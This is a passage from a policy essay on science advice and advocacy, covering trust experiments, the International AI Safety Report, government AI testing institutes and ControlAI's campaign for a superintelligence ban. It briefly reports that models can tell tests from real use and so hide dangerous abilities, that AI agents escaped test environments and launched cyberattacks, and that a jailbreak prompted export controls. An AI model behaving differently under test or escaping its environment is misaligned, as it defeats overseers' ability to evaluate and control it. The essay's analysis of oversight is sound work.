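In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new page design. Zhang compared the answers of people who preferred Biden with those of people who preferred Donald Trump.

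The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and by the usual conventions these are medium to large effects. Zhang also tested behaviour by offering participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the page design, 37% asked for the article from *Nature*. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement.

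Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists generally, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower for being informed and 0.16 lower for being unbiased. These drops were much smaller than those for *Nature*, but they affected scientists who had not endorsed anyone. Biden supporters did not offset these losses. They thought *Nature* was slightly better informed, but their trust in scientists generally did not measurably change.

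The civil disobedience experiment also found that the protest reduced trust in the scientist's field as well as in the scientist. People thus seem to blame other scientists for an election endorsement or a disruptive protest, but not for an ordinary policy recommendation. Zhang similarly suggests that the results differ from Kotcher's because telling people how to vote is stronger advocacy than supporting a policy.

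An adviser cannot rely on the public to distinguish advocating a policy from supporting a party. When one party opposes school closures and the other supports them, a scientist who argues for closing schools may sound like a party supporter. Kotcher's team did not test any openly partisan statements.

### Whether people accept the message

Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Bristol, told Eos in a comment on Kotcher's results that a scientist can remain credible without changing anyone's mind. In the Dutch experiment, the advocate's readers found him slightly more credible than the arbiter's readers found the arbiter, but they felt no more inclined to green their gardens.

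Trust can also fall without making the message less persuasive. The conventional activist in the first experiment on activism seemed less competent but was just as persuasive. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had just read about the endorsement were not measurably less likely to believe it. In this experiment, *Nature* lost the trust of many Trump supporters, and its endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic.

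*Endorsements vs. information* reports a more encouraging result for a real government adviser during the pandemic. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, researchers told some Americans that Anthony Fauci endorsed getting one. His endorsement raised the share who intended to be vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement lowered it by about 9 points.

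The estimate for Fauci is imprecise, and the true gain could be anywhere from about one point to ten. Republicans' trust in him had already fallen sharply by that autumn, but his advice apparently still had some influence on them. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether their trust in him changed.

### What people say they want

Most people do not object to scientists taking part in policymaking. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. They found that 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed, so roughly half were in favour.

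Answers varied between countries and within them. Younger, richer, urban or university-educated people tended to approve of scientists' involvement, while conservatives and people on the right tended to disapprove. People who already trusted scientists were strongly in favour, especially in English-speaking countries, but this does not show that involvement creates trust. They may only want to hear more from experts they already believe.

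The survey asked about advocacy by scientists in general and named no policy, so people could easily support it by imagining scientists campaigning for something they liked. It also ran online and probably included too many educated people in some countries, which would tend to overstate support.

German surveys found that people can want political decisions to be based on science without wanting scientists to get involved in politics. According to *An anchor in troubled times*, the share who agreed that political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. People also became more likely to say that it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2019 survey asked about climate protests and the later ones about the coronavirus. But someone who holds both views would presumably prefer an arbiter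 or a broker to an advocate.

### Years of campaigning

Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from people who read one short text and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas Independent SAGE gave weekly briefings for much of the pandemic. A small loss of trust might grow with repeated briefings, or fade as people got used to the group. Zhang found a hint of fading in a study of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden. The endorsement reduced trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. People who already see a scientist as a campaigner may have less trust left to lose.

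Polls cover longer periods but cannot isolate the effect of advocacy. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, argues that authoritative institutions lose considerable trust when they engage in partisan advocacy, among independents as well as conservatives. He notes that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in 2020 to 23% in 2023, before recovering modestly. Scientists' advocacy may have contributed to the fall, but so may the school closures, vaccine mandates and politicians' attacks on health officials of the same years.

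None of these experiments tested an official adviser who campaigns against government policy, as a member of SAGE would have done by publicly demanding a lockdown. The public might admire the adviser's courage or conclude that the official advice had been political all along. Ministers might react differently, and surveys of the public cannot measure whether ministers would still confide in that adviser.

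The experiments did not test AI researchers. The Dutch and German studies used fictional university professors, but many AI researchers work for companies that would gain or lose from the policies they recommend. The public might well be less forgiving of advocacy from these researchers.

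## The International AI Safety Report and government AI institutes

Governments can also get advice about AI from bodies that the companies do not run. Since 2023 they have commissioned an international survey of the research and set up national institutes to test individual models. Officially, both do much the same job as SAGE, supplying facts and leaving decisions to ministers.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

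The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what harm it may cause. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

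More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. The writers had full discretion over which comments to accept. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, served as the secretariat.

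The International AI Safety Report's writers have more freedom than the IPCC's, whose summaries governments must approve line by line. Nominees from 29 countries gave "technical feedback only". But no government has formally endorsed the findings, so any government can disown them individually. The 29 countries also include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

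The 2026 edition covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It sorts the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

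### Arbiter or partial broker?

The report "does not make specific policy recommendations". That rules out open advocacy, but an arbiter or an honest broker could follow that rule.

The International AI Safety Report is closest to a science arbiter in its account of capabilities and risks. Governments set the broad subject and the writers summarise the evidence, but the writers also chose what to leave out. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had discussed, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. This was partly because a new UN scientific panel would cover the broader concerns. The writers consulted widely and explained the change, as a body should when it narrows its own question, but a minister who reads only this edition will still come away thinking more about weapons than about copyright.

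The report partly serves as an honest broker when it covers possible responses to the risks. One chapter discusses companies' risk management, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. A minister who had only considered regulating developers might learn that the government could also prepare for harms it fails to prevent. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report describes both risks and lets the reader decide which is worse.

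A minister who learns about a safeguard, such as having outside experts test models before release, must still choose a policy. The government could require such tests by law, pay for them, or leave them to companies, and each choice would have different drawbacks. To compare them, the minister may end up relying on advocates, which was Pielke's complaint about the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report could avoid this problem by describing the probable consequences of each choice, which would not break its rule against recommending policies.

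Some journalists still read the report as a verdict on AI safeguards. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* described it as a state-of-play document, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* said it had found existing safety measures inadequate. Researchers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but they cannot settle how many failures people will tolerate, and whether the safeguard is adequate depends on both. Bengio had encouraged heise's reading a little by calling the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in the press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

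### The chair as an advocate

Bengio went much further in his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He called for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. He also wanted countries to agree that nobody should develop an AI system capable of large-scale harm. In November he gave another public warning, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

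The speech was open issue advocacy. Bengio asked for particular policies and talked about his fears for his children and grandson, so it was unlikely to be mistaken for a summary of the literature. His tone was also more alarmed than in February. The report describes some risks as uncertain, while in the speech he called the dangers "real and imminent". New evidence may explain the change, since he spoke after AI agents had escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks.

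Pielke objected when Rajendra Pachauri campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol while chairing the IPCC. Bengio has a better defence than Pachauri, because he did not mention the International AI Safety Report in his speech. But he also did not say he was speaking only for himself, and many of the diplomats listening came from countries that had nominated experts to his panel.

The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair. It also lists his post at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. That affiliation is relevant when he tells the Security Council that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, because LawZero is trying to find one.

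Declaring both roles lets a listener accept Bengio's account of the evidence and reject his case for licensing. It is less useful to a reader who wonders whether his policy views influenced the report, because he has ultimate responsibility for it and outsiders cannot see which comments the writers rejected. But a chair would find it hard to slant a document with more than 30 writers when the companies he wants to license are among its reviewers. It would also be hard to find an eminent AI researcher with no opinion about AI policy, and a chair who kept quiet about his opinion would be a worse choice than Bengio.

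One person can therefore hold both roles, but a disclaimer in small print is not enough. Bengio could begin each speech by saying he does not speak for the report. The report could list his policy positions beside his affiliations, and someone who disagrees with him about licensing could oversee the chapter on managing risks. These steps would take little effort. The experiments on trust suggest that advocates lose credibility mainly with people who dislike the policy, and a government that opposes licensing is the kind of reader that needs to trust the next edition.

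### Institutes that test models

Ministers cannot learn from an annual survey whether a model due for release next month is dangerous. Two months after the 2026 edition appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and governments needed information about that specific model.

Several countries have set up institutes to answer such questions. In Seoul in 2024, these countries agreed on a common purpose for the institutes. Their statement, quoted by the legal research group LawAI, describes the institutes' work as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". This description does not include choosing policies or approving products, so the institutes began as science arbiters.

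The UK's institute, which opened in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether the models might escape human control. It has no legal power to demand models and relies on companies to share them. Ministers set its remit, and its scientists design the tests. It publishes research, some of its test results, and software that others can use to run their own tests.

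Its US counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and left out some frontier developers. Many of those left out later joined, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

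A chemistry test released in October 2026 shows how the arbiter's role can work. Scale AI developed it with the US centre to measure "uplift", or how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

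Scale had asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's head of policy said that the government also had to make the final policy decisions. This division of roles is about as clear as one could hope for. But a minister cannot tell from a score of 67% whether a model is too dangerous to release, and nobody has said what score would show that it is.

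### From safety to security

The UK and US governments both gave their AI safety institutes new names in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to stay out of questions about free speech. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST 2025). By October 2026 the US centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

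*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes both changes as a move from safety towards security. The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift in US policy. The government's concerns under President Biden included whether AI systems reflected human values, while under President Trump they have been more about threats such as cyberattacks.

Unlike SAGE's modellers in early 2020, the AI institutes know which subjects their ministers care about. A focus on "security" helps scientists decide which harms to look for but, like Johnson's aim of protecting the vulnerable, doesn't specify how much risk the government will tolerate.

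A narrow remit can also leave ministers unaware of what they don't know, as the shortage of work on lockdowns may have done in March 2020. If an institute stops studying biased decisions by AI systems, a later minister may take the lack of findings to mean there is no problem. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, particularly for a small staff, but they should say publicly which subjects they have told the institute to drop.

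The American centre's remit creates a conflict that SAGE never had. The Department of Commerce also instructed the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government. The centre therefore has to both find out whether American models are dangerous and help protect their makers from foreign regulators, who would want to know about any danger it found.

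The US center for AI safety has little protection from political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

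Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. SAGE benefited from direct access to ministers, but Vallance and Whitty deliberately kept political discussions away from its scientists. Under the American plan, by contrast, testers would report to political appointees.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes some material. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift, and its website has an item about a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Guidance on methods is useful, but the public cannot use it to find out how an American model performed. If the centre publishes results only for Chinese models, readers will not be able to compare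 them with American ones, even if every result is accurate.

### When a test can hold up a release

An arbiter's finding has a different effect when it can stop a company from releasing a product. The US government gained something close to that power in the summer of 2026, through steps that happened in roughly this order.

- **2 June:** Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received them.
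- **12 June:** The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use.
- **26 June:** OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes it as calling "diversion risks". By the next day Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
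- **8 July:** The news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.
- **3 August:** The White House said the voluntary framework was final, but kept the document, the test metrics and the starting date to itself, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported.

The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security argues that it could not have, because the president would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government created a licensing system anyway. He says that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after the government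 had forced one company's models off the market, its requests to other companies carried an implicit threat.

Conner opposes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Events in June and July support his description. When the government asked, OpenAI changed its plan for an open launch and then waited for approval. It is harder to say whether the description fits the framework that followed. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

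Scientific testing seems to have played little part in the most drastic decision. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the controls of 12 June, which rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. If so, the government made the decision without a scientific arbiter, rather than turning one into a decision-maker.

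The executive order brings testers into the decision, but mainly from outside the Commerce Department. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, is only consulted. Designating a model involves two jobs. The first is measuring how well it can hack into a computer, which is a factual task. The second is deciding how much hacking ability should trigger government review, which means weighing the danger of an attack against the harm from delay, including harm to people who would use the model to defend their systems. An agency that does both is no longer only an arbiter. Choosing which trusted partners get early access is even less of a scientific question.

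Testers can affect whether a product is released without making the decision themselves. A vaccine committee, Pielke's usual example of an arbiter, can keep a vaccine off the market. It can remain an arbiter because the law sets the standard beforehand, the regulator makes the decision, and everyone can read the reasons. The American arrangements for AI lack a public standard and public reasons, so a company whose model fails cannot easily show that the test was wrong, and citizens cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker was on good terms with the president.

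The threshold matters even more when results are uncertain. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 could not rule out that their models would help a novice build a biological weapon, but they had not found that the models would. Such a result allows release if the government must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, but blocks release if the developer must show that it is safe, as Bengio proposes. Testing cannot settle which rule to use, so a tester who applies one without saying so has made a policy decision.

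Testers may also let the likely consequences of a result affect how they report it. A scientist who knows that an alarming result will cost a company months of sales, or embarrass the minister in charge, has a reason to word it mildly, while one who fears a catastrophe may word it more strongly. SAGE's modellers held back even though they could not impose a lockdown. Testers whose results can block a release are likely to feel more pressure. Publishing their methods and results would give other scientists a chance to notice when testers give in to it.

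The James Madison Institute would prefer that the government have no power to block releases. Developers would share unusually capable models with the Commerce Department's testers a few weeks before release, so that the government could prepare for any threats. The institute warns that a power to stop releases would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Its proposal would keep the testers much closer to the arbiter's role, but a government that learned of a serious danger would depend on the company to delay the release. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. He accepts that test results will sometimes stop a release, and tries to make somebody accountable for the decision.

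The American rules matter to other governments too. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute depends on companies' willingness to share, and most of the leading developers are American. If the US government told them to stop, the institute could have nothing new to tell ministers about the most capable models, even if it kept its staff, budget and freedom to publish.

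## Open campaigning on AI risk

The International AI Safety Report leaves policy to governments, but ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, urges them to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Independent SAGE took about two years to describe itself as an advocate, whereas ControlAI states on the web page about its American work that it "advocates for a global prohibition". It adds that it does not support measures such as a moratorium on data centres, because they would not deal with the risk of extinction.

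### How ControlAI briefed UK lawmakers

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began its campaign in autumn 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work there, wrote to politicians she had never met, followed up relentlessly, and asked those she met to suggest a colleague. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 politicians by mid-May 2025, split fairly evenly between MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives a total of 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with the politicians themselves and 14 with only their staff.

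She asked politicians to sign a short public statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which it says "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to deliver the binding regulation that the government promised in 2024 for the most powerful systems.

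Staff and MPs who saw the text early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers did. García Martínez thinks the briefings worked partly because MPs have few staff, who rarely have time to study AI, and because MPs welcomed a chance to ask "silly questions". She brought press articles and opinion polls to show that voters cared. After a politician interrupted her to ask what to do next, she also learned to suggest a next step. Once 40 or 50 had signed, recruiting became easier because constituents wrote to their MPs and supporters introduced their colleagues.

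This is one campaigner's account of her own success, and politicians who accept an invitation to hear about AI risk are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore it. Her figures do support the claim that the campaign began to spread by itself. If one in three of the 126 politicians had signed, ControlAI would have had 42 supporters by February 2026, but it had more than 100. Either she became much more persuasive, or many supporters joined without a first briefing from her.

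### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot check what García Martínez said in private meetings, but they can see some of the results. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax opened a debate on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, then asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and champion an international ban. Hansard also records that on 4 June Lord Watson pressed the government on its promise of binding regulation and, towards the end of his speech, said he had joined the campaign. Both men told their listeners they were working with a campaign group, as open advocates should.

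ControlAI also drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would create new criminal offences, with possible prison sentences, but that bills of this kind very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined to back it, but ministers were still considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

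ControlAI therefore got its proposal before Parliament within two years, which is impressive for a group that started with no contacts. It is harder to say how much of politicians' interest in AI risk it created. Other groups were campaigning too, and Hansard (2025) records an MP thanking two people from PauseAI for help with a debate that December. García Martínez herself partly credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. In September 2026, MPs questioned Burnham about AI after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that it could end humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. They might have done so without ever meeting ControlAI.

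The number of supporters can also mislead. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives ControlAI's own count of 125 signatories by May 2026. They signed a statement that asks for binding regulation and does not mention a ban. But ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with a call to prohibit superintelligence and says further down that more than 125 UK lawmakers support "our campaign". A visitor could easily conclude that all of these lawmakers want a ban. Dozens of them cannot have signed the September letter, which did ask for a ban, although some may never have seen it.

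### Borrowing scientists' authority

García Martínez says she begins her briefings with the scientists because she is not an expert herself. If she told politicians that AI could cause human extinction, they would ask how, and she would have to prove it. Instead, she shows them the people who signed a public warning in 2023, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explains what worries the signatories.

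A non-scientist can reasonably argue this way, as long as the campaign accurately reports what the scientists said. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence warning in 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a call to halt the development of superintelligence. The table separates each statement's claims from its demands.

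| Statement | What it asserts as fact | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | AI poses some risk of human extinction (implied) | Reducing that risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| ControlAI's UK statement | Experts have given this warning, and superintelligent AI would compromise security | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists do not yet broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely (implied) | A ban until they do agree and the public strongly supports building it |

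The 2023 statement does not specify how large the risk is, when it might arrive or what governments should do about it. Company heads could therefore sign the same sentence as some of their critics, but a signature does not show that the signatory wants a ban. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the 2025 call when it was published.

The 2025 call is open issue advocacy, and it keeps facts and values apart fairly well. Scientists could report whether they agree that superintelligence would be safe, while the public would decide whether it wanted superintelligence at all. But the call would ban building it until scientists agree it is safe, rather than allow it until someone proves it dangerous, and that choice is a value judgement about which mistake would be worse. The judgement is easy to defend because the mistake it guards against could lead to extinction.

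Campaigners and politicians sometimes exaggerate experts' claims when repeating them. ControlAI's home page says that top experts consider the extinction risk from AI "on par with nuclear war". Sobel used nearly the same words in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The 2023 statement put AI and nuclear war on the same list of priorities, but it did not say the risks were equal. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%. *Cheat sheet*, a page of talking points for volunteers, gives the same figure for "civilizational catastrophe", which need not kill everyone.

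Several warnings may also come from the same few people. García Martínez recommends citing the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, but Bengio chairs that report and signed the 2023 statement. A politician who sees both documents might take them for two independent opinions.

### Are there too few advocates?

Many people who work on AI safety want more campaigning. They often cite an estimate that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The head of a small Washington advocacy group made the estimate in spring 2025 from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorting people mainly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" as an advocate. After allowing for people who split their time, the totals were the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

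The count is rough. Its author made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance and did not publish the list, but offered to consider sharing it with anyone who had a legitimate reason to see it. Others could repeat the count from public information, though they might judge some cases differently. Job titles also don't show which researchers spend part of their week briefing officials. The author left out the ten people at their own organisation, which expected to run out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. The author had an obvious interest in showing that advocacy needed more funding. Still, these errors would have to be very large for advocates to outnumber researchers.

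It is less clear that the imbalance between research and advocacy is a mistake. The author argues by analogy that two people with a year to build houses would be foolish to have one of them only survey the land. The analogy assumes that persuading politicians is the main job and that research matters only because it helps advocates. But every advocate in the country can use the same good study, and without it they might all campaign for a law that does not work.

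The head of the French think tank CeSIA makes a better argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Companies and governments already neglect safety measures that experts have recommended for years, so finding more measures will not help much until someone enforces them. For example, the United States still does not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This is good evidence that politics is holding back some simple measures, but not that anyone knows how to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would need much more research. The author discloses a personal stake, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

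Advocates also point to how often politicians hear from industry. According to the CeSIA essay, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Most of those companies also lobby on many other subjects, so that number isn't directly comparable with the 56 or so safety advocates. The Commission figures are more persuasive because all of those meetings were about AI. Officials who meet mainly with companies will hear mostly about the options those companies prefer.

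### Does campaigning damage experts' standing?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is among those who argue that campaigning damages the standing of AI safety experts. In an example he gives, Paul, a "head of AI security", warns Congress about losing control of AI. People soon notice that he looks a lot like Saul, a "head of AI safety" who has been making the same case for years. Paul needs to explain the difference, and his answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". If politicians decide that he chose the word "security" to please them, they may also doubt his next technical warning.

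One of Leicht's readers compares this to the campaign against nuclear testing in the 1950s. Scientists relied on their expertise to argue for a test ban, but equally qualified scientists questioned whether it would work. According to the history the reader quotes, the dispute weakened both the ban and the public's view of scientists as objective experts. Yet governments signed a partial ban in 1963, so a campaign can damage scientists' standing and still achieve something worthwhile. The scientists seem to have lost standing because they presented a disputed policy as a matter of expertise. They might have lost less if they had said openly that they were weighing the dangers of testing against the military risks of stopping.

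Campaigning may also harm experts who take no part in it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a careers guide that favours more advocacy, warns that even one badly run meeting could reduce other groups' access or credibility. The UK's AI Security Institute would be especially exposed if ministers came to see its scientists as campaigners, because a government could shut it down overnight, as Lord Tarassenko told the Lords in June 2026.

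ControlAI's campaign has not obviously done this kind of damage in Britain. Its supporters come from several parties, and García Martínez found that a politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went. But she says politicians are too polite to tell her when they think a meeting has wasted their time, so she would be unlikely to hear about any damage. The experiments on trust suggest that advocates mainly lose credibility with people who dislike the policy. That is a bigger danger in Washington, where the administration opposes strict regulation.

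Keeping quiet about risks can also damage officials' trust. According to the head of CeSIA, about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation. It mentioned "unacceptable risks" but named none, because the organisations feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own version, which named the risks. If officials later learned what the other groups had been worried about, they would have good reason to wonder what else those groups were holding back.

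### Stealth advocacy on both sides

ControlAI mostly avoids stealth issue advocacy, since it says what it wants and why. But on the page about its UK work, it calls for a ban on superintelligence "as AI experts assess it poses an extinction risk", as though the warning alone justified the ban. Someone who accepts the warning could still prefer licensing, or doubt that every country would obey a ban. To justify a ban, a campaigner also has to argue that nothing milder would be enough and that avoiding the risk is worth giving up whatever good superintelligence might do.

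García Martínez makes a similar leap when she says that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Sobel was more careful in Parliament when he said that nobody knows how to keep it under control. His claim is about current knowledge, and it supports a ban that ends if someone finds out how to control superintelligence, much like the ban in the 2025 call.

Some AI company employees have separated their forecasts from the policies they support. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one supporter, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer, predicted that the present course would most likely end in "existential catastrophe", and said that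 a ban would be a positive change. Listeners can disagree with either his forecast or his policy, and they know that both are his personal views.

Opponents of regulation can campaign just as openly. Lord Young told the Lords in June 2026 that a growing industry did not need more rules, which would put Britain at a disadvantage and favour large companies over small ones. He also claimed that companies have a commercial reason to put safety first, citing Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for testing. By September, the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the American bill would ban.

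Stealth advocacy against regulation is harder to notice, because doing nothing can look like having no policy. Sobel quotes an OpenAI blog post which says that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that this "requires more technical work". Few people would disagree, but the passage does not mention the option of not building such systems. A reader may conclude that the only question left is a technical one, for companies such as OpenAI to solve while they continue development. OpenAI may well discuss other options elsewhere, but here it treats continued development as something everyone already accepts.

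Governments do this too. In February 2026, according to Hansard, the government told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation. Scientists can estimate how likely an accident is, but they cannot say how likely it must be before a law is necessary. Around the same time, the House of Lords Library, which prepares neutral briefings for peers, wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It added that some of the abilities they would need were improving. That is a science arbiter's answer, and it supports waiting only if Parliament could still act in time once systems had those abilities. Ministers who think it is too early to legislate should say what evidence would change their minds, and why they expect to see it before it is too late.

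## Which role AI safety researchers should take

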